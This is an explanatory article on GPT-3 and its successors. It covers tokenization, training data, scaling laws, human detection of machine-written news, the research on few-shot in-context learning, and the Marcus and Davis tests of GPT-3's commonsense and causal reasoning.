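# GPT-3 and its successors: fluent text, unreliable causal reasoning, and the effects of instruction tuning and code training

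## What was GPT-3, and why did its text read so well?

GPT-3, short for Generative Pre-trained Transformer 3, is a language model that the artificial intelligence company OpenAI published in 2020. A language model assigns probabilities to pieces of text, and it can write by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any comparable model before it. It wrote short news stories that American readers could barely tell from real ones, but it often failed simple questions about what causes what. In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI trained its successors further on written instructions and program code, and those models became easier to direct and better at problems that take several steps. How much each kind of training contributed is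 still partly unsettled.

The original GPT-3 was a base model, meaning OpenAI trained it only to predict text and gave it no later training to follow instructions. OpenAI called the largest version davinci.

### Predicting the next token

GPT-3 handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. It uses the tokenizer from its predecessor, GPT-2, which Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single bytes and merges frequent combinations into longer units, so a frequent word becomes one token and a rare name splits into several. A token averages about 0.7 of a word.

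The network that processes these tokens is a transformer. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues set out the basic design for the first GPT model in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* in 2018, and the later models kept it with small changes. The network first turns each token into a long list of numbers and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The first part, self-attention, updates the list at each position with information from the lists at other positions, in proportions that the network computes from the text. The numbers for a pronoun can therefore include information about the name it stands for. The second part, a feed-forward layer, transforms the list at each position separately. After the last block, the network produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-3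 has 96 of these blocks, and its lists are 12,288 numbers long.

In the GPT models, a mask on self-attention blocks each position from using later tokens, so every prediction depends only on earlier ones. Researchers call such a system a causal language model, and *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) uses the term in this sense. "Causal" here refers only to the left-to-right order and does not imply that the model can work out causes and effects.

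Training adjusts the parameters so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that really comes next. The usual way to write this is as a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

L(Θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the i-th token of the training text, n is the number of tokens, Θ is the parameters, and k is the length of the context window, which is the earlier text the model can use. If the network gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss much more. The training algorithm takes a batch of text, computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with the next batch. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every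 position.

This stage is called pre-training. The first GPT model then went through a second stage, fine-tuning, in which training continued on labelled examples of one task, such as exam questions with their correct answers. Fine-tuning works well but typically needs thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues skipped it and instead put a few solved examples of a task into the text that GPT-3 was to continue, a method known as few-shot prompting.

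### From scores to sentences

A function called softmax converts the network's scores into probabilities. For a token with score uᵢ, the probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

where t is the temperature, a setting that the user chooses. Suppose there are only three candidate tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Lower temperatures therefore concentrate the choice on the leading candidate. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

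*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed with GPT-2 that searching for the most probable text can produce heavy repetition. The model was given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the continuation was chosen by beam search, a method that looks for a continuation that is highly probable as a whole. The result repeated the name of a Mexican university again and again. Such repetition was self-reinforcing because each repeat of a phrase made the next more probable. Drawing from the full distribution produced incoherent text instead. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together have substantial probability, so sooner or later the program draws one that makes no sense, and the text drifts into gibberish from there.

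Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top candidates whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold and draws the next token only from that set. Brown and colleagues used it with a threshold of 0.9 when they had GPT-3 write poems in the style of Wallace Stevens. Machine prose is therefore readable partly because of how tokens are drawn, and the same model can produce either repetitive text or a passable poem depending on the method.

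### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and a context window of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI trained it on WebText, 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web documents. The company collected these documents by following links on Reddit that had earned at least a minimal score from users.

GPT-3 has mostly the same design as GPT-2 but is much larger. The one architectural change that Brown and colleagues mention is that attention in alternate layers covers only a limited band of tokens, which saves computation. The context window doubled to 2,048 tokens, and the number of parameters rose more than a hundredfold. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens. It also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens to isolate the effect of size. The training mixture was as follows.

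| Source | Share of training mix | Times seen in training | Tokens available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages, filtered) | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 (books from the internet) | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 (books from the internet) | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and much of it is junk. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. It trained a classifier to recognise documents that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books, kept mainly the documents that scored well, and removed near-duplicates. It then sampled the better sources more often than their size warranted. GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia more than three times over,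 but on less than half of the filtered crawl. A model that imitates its training text will write better if that text is better written, so this selection probably helped GPT-3's prose. However, the paper did not separate the effect of the data on readers' judgements from the effect of the model's size.

None of the five sources is a dedicated collection of program code, but web pages do contain some. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarised an October 2020 workshop at which some participants pointed out that GPT-3's training data already held prose, data tables and computer code. Any comparison with the later models that OpenAI deliberately trained on code is therefore between a model trained on a little code and models trained on a lot.

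### The case for a larger model

Building GPT-3 was a bet on a regularity that OpenAI researchers had published a few months earlier. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss fell along a power law. When neither data nor training time is the bottleneck,

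L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and positions, and N꜀ is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. On this formula the step from 1.5 to 175 billion parameters would multiply it by about 0.70. Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.050. These are small exponents. Ten times the computation, spent as well as possible, lowers the loss by about 11%. But the decline was very steady, and the exact shape of the network (many thin layers or fewer thick ones) hardly affected it.

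The largest model behind these fits had 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger. Brown and colleagues found that the loss still followed the power law over another two orders of magnitude of computation, with at most a slight departure. On the Penn Treebank, a text collection that predates the modern internet, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so 20.5 corresponds to an even choice among about twenty words at each step. One participant in the workshop that Tamkin and colleagues summarised said that the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

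That description was too generous. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical fits, with slopes that vary between experimental settings and a floor below which the loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues were also wrong to recommend spending most of any extra computation on model size and relatively little on data, a pattern that GPT-3 fits. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which drew on more than 400 training runs, concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on that principle, beat GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, while the rule of thumb drawn from Chinchilla is 20. By that standard, GPT-3 was much too large for its training data. Developers now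 often go far past 20 because a small model with long training is cheaper to run.

A lower loss makes text read well partly because the formula counts every token equally. Most tokens in a news story follow from grammar, idiom and the conventions of the genre, and only a few depend on a particular fact or on whether one event could have caused another. A network can therefore lower its average loss a great deal by getting the style right, and style is mostly what a skimming reader notices. Brown and colleagues named the equal weighting as a limitation of their method. A participant in the 2020 workshop also complained that people care far more about a wrong age than about a misplaced preposition, but that the training objective does not make this distinction.

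### The news-article experiment

OpenAI tested how convincing the prose was by asking people to tell it from human writing. Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com that were not in the training data, and had each of their models write an article for each one. The prompt also included three earlier news articles, because without them GPT-3 tended to treat a proposed first sentence as a tweet and continue with replies. Each model wrote five versions per title, and a program kept the one closest in length to the human article, so nobody could pick the best. The articles were about 200 words long.

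For each model, the researchers recruited around 80 people in the United States. Each participant rated 25 articles, about half written by people and half by the model, on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses, so guessing would give 50%. To check that people were paying attention, the researchers had another group judge articles from a deliberately bad model. This was a small network with no example articles in its prompt and extra randomness in its output.

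Participants recognised the bad model's articles with 86% accuracy, and those from the smallest real model, which had 125 million parameters, with 76%. Accuracy fell unevenly as the models grew, to 55% at 13 billion parameters and 52% for the full GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%). Participants also spent longer on the articles from larger models, so a lack of effort does not explain the decline.

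A smaller follow-up used longer texts. The researchers chose 12 world news articles from Reuters, averaging 569 words, and GPT-3 wrote counterparts averaging 498. To encourage closer reading, the researchers showed the articles in stages, with comprehension questions, to two new groups of about 80 people. Readers' accuracy was 88% for the bad model and again 52% for GPT-3.

The most deceptive article reported that the United Methodist Church had agreed to split over gay marriage. Only 12% of judgements on it were correct. It reads like a news digest, with attributions to the Washington Post and background on earlier disputes. It also says that the church's first split came in 1968, when a group left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. In fact, the Methodists merged with that church in 1968. Participants had been told not to look anything up, so they could not check claims like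 this one. The easiest fake to spot, with 61% accuracy, was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a tuxedo, and in it a television host says "You can change your mind" three times in a row.

The experiment measured whether members of the public, reading short pieces without reference material, could tell if a person or a model had written them. It did not measure whether the pieces were true or whether the events in them were consistent with each other, and GPT-3 did not have to answer any question that had a right answer. A title and subtitle leave a writer free to make up the rest, which suits next-token prediction best.

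### Later detection studies

Independent researchers soon got the same result on other kinds of text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave stories, local news and recipes to 780 untrained readers. The readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine had written a text 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. The drop was steepest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers in the GPT-3 groups guessed "human" about two thirds of the time, although GPT-3 had written half of the texts. *Real or Fake Text?* (2022) cites a study in which raters found GPT-3's output more human-like than actual human writing.

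In a sample of 150 responses from the study by Clark and colleagues, 47% of the reasons readers gave for deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a text concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. Readers cited the same feature for opposite verdicts, as when one person took spelling mistakes as proof of a human writer and another took them as proof of a machine. Three practice rounds with explained answers raised accuracy only to 55%, without a significant gain in any one of the three kinds of text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the research, reports that people tend to credit a human with text that is more grammatical and uses shorter words and more common word pairs, although all three are more typical of machine text.

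Closer reading revealed differences between GPT-3's text and human writing that quick overall judgments missed. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to mark and classify individual errors in news paragraphs, and collected more than 41,000 marked passages. The ten error categories included redundancy, incoherence and errors of common sense. The annotations showed clear gaps between human text and the output of models of several sizes, including GPT-3.

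Results with newer models depend heavily on who is reading. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, gathered 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people on news fragments and found no reliable ability to tell human writing from that of six models, although about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, which left few human texts for comparison. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of various kinds of AI-generated content. In 17 of them, the researchers doubted that people did better than chance, and the others reported accuracies from 54% to 78%. By contrast, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, showed 300 non-fiction articles to hired annotators who often wrote with language models. The majority vote of five such annotators was wrong about one article. They relied heavily on characteristic words, and the models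 were much later than GPT-3, so the same people might not have caught GPT-3 in 2020. Still, GPT-3's readers had hardly ever seen machine prose, and the 52% may reflect that inexperience more than how human the prose was.

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3's samples sometimes repeated themselves in substance over the length of a document, lost coherence in sufficiently long passages, contradicted themselves, and occasionally contained sentences or paragraphs that did not follow from what came before. Such faults have limited room to build up in articles of 200 or 500 words. GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens holds roughly 1,400 words, and once a text exceeds that length, the model no longer has access to the beginning. Brown and colleagues also observed informally that GPT-3 had special difficulty with everyday physics, a weakness unrelated to length.

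## How did examples in a prompt get it to perform a task?

GPT-3 can only continue a text, so to get it to perform a task, a user has to write a text whose likely continuation is the answer. Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples, a one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many examples as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. The model's weights stay the same in all three. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for the improvement that comes from the contents of the prompt.

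Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, used a prompt of this kind to classify the sentiment of film reviews:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first two lines are solved examples and the third is the test. The testing program checks whether GPT-3 gives "Positive" or "Negative" the higher probability as the next token.

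### Scoring answers by likelihood

Multiple-choice questions work in a similar way, except that each option may be several tokens long. The program appends each option to the prompt in turn and reads off the probability GPT-3 assigns to it. An option's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with every extra token, and longer options would tend to score lower. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore compared the likelihood per token.

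On three sets of exam-style questions (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE), they got better results with a different correction:

score = P(completion | context) / P(completion | answer context)

Here the context is the prompt with the question, and the answer context is just the string "Answer: " or "A: ". The denominator is therefore the option's probability when no question is given. Suppose a wrong option has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.001 after "Answer: " alone, while the right option has 0.001 and 0.0001. The wrong option is more probable after the question, but its score is 2 and the right option's is 10. The ratio favours the option whose probability the question raises by the largest factor, so a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

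In Winograd problems, the task is to identify what a pronoun refers to. The researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to the words that followed. In one example, Grace trades her sweater for a jacket, and they tested whether "looks dowdy on her" was more probable after "She thinks the sweater" or "She thinks the jacket". In all of these tests, GPT-3 only had to rank options the researchers supplied. For tasks with free-form answers, it had to write the answer itself, and the researchers used beam search to choose the text.

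### Where examples helped and where they did not

The value of examples varied greatly from task to task. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model in per cent.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story or instructions) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
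| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| SAT word analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring words with rotated letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Restoring reversed words | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In LAMBADA, a model must predict the final word of a passage, but ordinary text doesn't indicate that the next word must end the sentence, so a language model also gives probability to words that would continue it. The few-shot prompt turned the task into filling a blank, with examples in which the answer was always one word. Accuracy was ten points higher than in the zero-shot test, but that test used a different layout, so the gain reflects both the layout and the examples. A single example lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model needed several to pick up the pattern. The smallest model lost almost 20 points with the few-shot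 prompt.

GPT-3's score on WebQuestions nearly tripled when the prompt included examples, although these answered only other questions. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unusual for GPT-3. If so, the examples mostly showed what an answer should look like, and the facts were already in the model.

Removing inserted symbols means turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". The researchers chose such puzzles because they were unlikely to occur in the training data, and they took the rise from 8% without examples to 67% with them as a sign that GPT-3 learned the task from the prompt. However, GPT-3 was told to unscramble the letters, which were already in order, so the misleading instruction may account for part of the low score without examples. The tokenizer makes all the letter puzzles harder, because a token often covers most of a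 word and hides its spelling.

Even with examples, GPT-3 stayed close to chance on some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. Given 32 examples, it scored 49.4% at deciding whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would give 50%. Several other phrasings of the question did not help. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's left-to-right design, since a model that processes text in both directions might be better at looking back and comparing. Still, on the SuperGLUE collection of language tests, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model that had been fine-tuned on 125,000 examples.

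### Arithmetic, and the question of sudden jumps

OpenAI tested GPT-3's arithmetic on 2,000 random problems of each type, phrased as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exactly correct answers. With few-shot prompts, GPT-3 got 100% of two-digit additions and 98.9% of two-digit subtractions right. It got 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right. Accuracy fell to 25–26% with four digits and 9–10% with five. It was 29.2% for multiplying two-digit numbers and 21.3% for one-digit problems with two operations, such as 9*(7+5).

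To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the sums, the researchers searched its training data for the three-digit test problems, written with symbols or with the words "plus" and "minus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests faulty calculation more than faulty recall. The search would have missed sums in other layouts, such as columns or tables, but these would have to be very common to explain 80% accuracy. But the steep decline in accuracy with longer numbers is evidence that GPT-3 had not learned the general procedure taught in schools, which works for numbers of any length.

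The 13-billion-parameter model solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time, and every other type of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full GPT-3 did better without examples than the smaller models did with them, so model size mattered more than examples for arithmetic.

Part of this apparent jump in ability comes from the scoring. Suppose a model must get all four parts of an answer right. If its accuracy on each part rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 6% to 24% to 66%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), and found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved much more smoothly with size under a metric that gave partial credit. The exact score is still the relevant one for someone who needs the correct sum. OpenAI also tested no model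 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so its results cannot show how abrupt the change was.

### Learning a task or recognising one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. They thought the answer probably differed by task. The ability to translate must come from pre-training, since a few dozen sentences in a prompt could not teach the model French, while letter puzzles and tasks with made-up words looked more like learning from the prompt.

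Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by giving models 16 examples with random labels in place of the correct ones, so that a glowing review might be labeled "negative". A model that learned the task from these pairs should do badly. They tested six models, each with two scoring methods, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. One of the models was Davinci, the original GPT-3, which they tested on only six datasets. In nearly all cases, random labels lowered the score by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

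Other changes did more damage. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the ordinary scoring method. When the researchers removed the pairing and listed only inputs or only labels, the models did about as well as with no examples. So the examples mainly supplied the set of possible answers, the type of input and the layout, while the link between input and answer came largely from pre-training. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks if learning means picking up that link, but that they did if it includes adapting to a format and becoming more accurate. These results are averages, and one model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts.

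Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already offered a theory that fits this picture. A web page usually has one underlying topic and form, such as a short biography, and a model that predicts its next words has to work out which. The theory calls this hidden factor a concept. Given a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. In the theory, the prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

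p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each additional example changes the relative weights of the concepts. If examples are on average half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten of them reduce the wrong concept's relative weight by a factor of about 1,000. With enough examples, only the right concept counts, and the model gives the answer most likely under that concept.

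Prompts make this inference harder because they do not resemble ordinary documents. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if each example provides more information about the concept than these odd transitions destroy. They also proved that errors shrink as the examples get longer, so the inputs help as well as the labels, much as Min and colleagues later observed. In experiments, small networks trained on artificial text learned in context only when the text had hidden concepts. But the proof assumes that the prompt's concept is among those behind the training text, so it explains how a model could select a familiar task but does little to explain how it could learn a new one. The theory also does not explain why larger networks did better in context than smaller ones with the same training loss.

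*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) looked for a mechanism inside the network by studying attention heads, the parallel units that make up a self-attention layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. If "Polish" followed "Curie" earlier in a text, the head makes "Polish" more likely after the next "Curie". These heads appeared during the same stage of training when models became much better at using earlier text. The evidence that the heads cause this improvement was strong in small models but mostly correlational in large ones. Copying also cannot produce "Polish" if the word has not yet occurred, so explaining the nationality prompt requires heads that match more abstract patterns.

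Random labels are a fairly weak test because they contain no competing rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, marking positive reviews "negative" and negative reviews "positive", but scored the answers against the correct labels. A model that only recognises the task should stay accurate, while one that follows the prompt should fall below 50%. On six two-way classification tasks, text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with instruction tuning, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the reversed rule. The original GPT-3 models, including davinci, fell only to about chance. This result fits neither side of the dispute well, because the labels affected davinci but it could not adopt a rule that contradicted what it had learned in pre-training.

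The paper attributes the ability to follow reversed labels to model size. The best evidence is PaLM, a Google model family whose versions differ only in size. Its small versions hardly reacted to the reversed labels, while accuracy fell as low as 31% in the PaLM models that followed them best. The comparison is much weaker for OpenAI's models, because the company had not published the size of text-davinci-002 and had also changed its training. Accuracy did not fall below chance in instruction-tuned versions of PaLM, which shows that training can matter as much as size. When meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual ones, larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones.

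Later results make it hard to argue that examples only help a model recognize a task. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually made two families of open models, LLaMa and Falcon, perform significantly worse. By 2025 researchers were treating recognition and learning as separate processes that can occur in the same model, and *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) looked for both in attention heads. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that a task's identity could be read from a model's internal activity throughout the prompt. A fuller representation, which could make another copy of the model perform the task without the whole prompt, appeared only at certain tokens.

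Learning something new from a prompt is still much harder for models than applying what they learned in training. *CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks that depend on knowledge supplied only in the prompt. GPT-5.1, the best model evaluated, solved 23.7% of them, though stronger models have come out since.

### Order, wording and answer format

GPT-3's accuracy could depend heavily on the order of the examples in its prompt. This suggests that it did not learn tasks from examples the way a person does, since order should make little difference to a person. Zhao and colleagues gave the version with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and tried them in every order. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With two examples, swapping them cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

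They traced this to three biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that were common in the training data. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. In a test with 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common. The first bias also explains why one example can be worse than none, since the model often just repeated that example's label.

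Their remedy, contextual calibration, resembles the ratio that Brown and colleagues used for exam questions. The program first replaces the test review with "N/A", which has no sentiment. With the film-review prompt above, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a 61.8% probability for "N/A". The program then divides each label's probability for the real review by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the largest result. If "Positive" has a 60% probability for the real review, it scores 0.60/0.618, or 0.97, and "Negative" scores 0.40/0.382, or 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". When the full GPT-3 classified news by topic with four examples, calibration raised its average accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and reduced the standard deviation across sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3.

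The order of the examples mattered less in larger models, but only on some tasks. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that the full GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film-review sentiment across different orders, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. It averaged 71.2% when telling subjective from objective sentences, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Good orders did not carry over between models either. How well an order worked for the 2.7-billion-parameter version had almost no correlation (0.05) with how well it worked for the full model. *Order Matters* (2025) still reports that it is difficult to find orders that work well everywhere.

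Adding more examples did not reliably improve accuracy. When GPT-3 sorted questions by type, its average accuracy fell from 60.2% with four examples to 45.6% with eight. Zhao and colleagues also tried 15 formats for the film reviews, including question-and-answer layouts, imitation web pages and different label names. Some formats did better on average, but the choice of examples made a large difference in all of them. An accuracy figure for GPT-3 therefore applies to the model with a particular prompt, and a wrong answer to one phrasing of a question is only weak evidence that the model would fail on another.

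## What went wrong when people asked GPT-3 about everyday causes?

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-3 scored 92% on COPA, a test of causes and effects, and 82.8% on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge. But Brown and colleagues also noticed informally that it had trouble with everyday physics, including questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" They gave no error rate.

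### Two multiple-choice tests

COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) pairs a statement with two candidate causes or effects. For "My body cast a shadow over the grass", the candidates are that the sun was rising and that the grass was cut. PIQA pairs a practical goal with two ways to reach it, which may differ by only a word or two. For sealing wood, for example, the options are to brush the sealant on or to drip it on with a brush. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 came within three points of the best fine-tuned model on COPA. On PIQA it beat the previous record of 79.4%, though people did more than ten points better than GPT-3.

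Guessing gives 50% on both tests, so the scores overstate how many answers the model knows. A model that knew 66% of the PIQA answers and guessed the rest would score about 83%, and one that knew 84% of the COPA answers and guessed the rest would score about 92%.

Multiple choice can also be easier than writing freely, because GPT-3 only has to rank the right option above the wrong one. If two options of equal length have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, and the first is correct, GPT-3 gets the question right even though 99.7% of the probability belongs to other continuations, many of which may be nonsense. When it writes freely, it draws from all of them. Longer answers also have more chances to go wrong. If each sentence is sensible 90% of the time, five in a row are sensible only 59% of the time. The wording of the options can help too. "Drip on sealant" is an odd phrase, and a model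 could rank it lower for that reason alone.

This does not fully explain GPT-3's mistake about cheese, since a yes-or-no question also has only two answers. The subject may matter more in that case, because the web is full of instructions for sealing wood, but people have little reason to write that cheese stays solid in a fridge.

### Had GPT-3 seen the questions before?

The high scores could also come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues therefore estimated the effect by comparing GPT-3's score on all the questions in a benchmark with its score on those that shared no run of 13 words with the training data. On a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the questions shared such a run, but most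 scores hardly changed when those questions were excluded.

PIQA was one of the exceptions. The check flagged 29% of its questions, and GPT-3 scored three points lower on the rest. The correct answers were not public, and PIQA came out after OpenAI assembled the training data, but that data included some web pages that the question writers had used. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, so Brown and colleagues suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier. They could not prove this, so they marked the PIQA score with an asterisk.

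They also checked the training data for the Winograd pronoun problems, which often depend on causal knowledge. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" has to be the trophy. The check flagged 45% of these problems, and manual inspection found that 132 of the 273 were in the training data, although in a different format. Leaving out the flagged problems lowered GPT-3's score by only 2.6%. GPT-3 scored 88.6% on the original set but 77.7% on Winogrande, a collection of similar problems chosen to be hard for language models. The choice of problems seems to have affected its score more than whether they were in the training data.

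Such a comparison can mislead if the clean questions happen to be easier than the rest, because that would hide an effect of memorisation. Still, the study found no sign that contamination affected COPA, and a three-point difference is too small to account for the PIQA result.

### The tests by Marcus and Davis

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-3 by having it continue short stories. OpenAI had not given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts in August 2020. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs, which covered about 80 distinct prompts. Summers-Stay ran most prompts twice, once at a temperature of 0, where GPT-3 always takes the most probable next token, and once at 0.7 with nucleus sampling and a penalty on repetition.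 Marcus and Davis judged 71 continuations reasonable, 70 clearly unreasonable, and 16 flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible.

In one prompt from Marcus and Davis, you absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. It looks fine, a cold keeps you from smelling it, and you are thirsty, so you drink it. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis also tried bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. At temperature 0, the drinker ended up in hospital in all three versions, which they counted as successes. At temperature 0.7, the drinker in the bleach version took two gulps and it tasted OK. Because GPT-3 also predicted harm from grape juice, the successes are poor evidence that it knew what bleach does. It may just have continued a story that reads like an accidental poisoning.

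Another prompt describes a dining table that is wider than the doorway to the living room. At temperature 0, GPT-3 proposed removing the door by cutting it in half with a table saw and taking away the top half. That would ruin the door without letting the table through, and a table saw is built into a workbench, so it can't cut a door that is still standing. Most people would tip the table on its side or take its legs off. At temperature 0.7, GPT-3 sensibly suggested taking the table apart.

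Marcus and Davis presented their results in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, where they called GPT-3's causal understanding "shaky". The article printed six continuations, all failures, and linked to the complete list. GPT-3 had succeeded at the other setting on at least two of the six prompts, the one about the table and one about lemonade stirred with a cigarette. Some of the grading was also a matter of judgement. In one story, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo when you were born. GPT-3 wrote that you were born in Barcelona, which Marcus and Davis counted as a success, although its next sentence was "You have never been to Barcelona".

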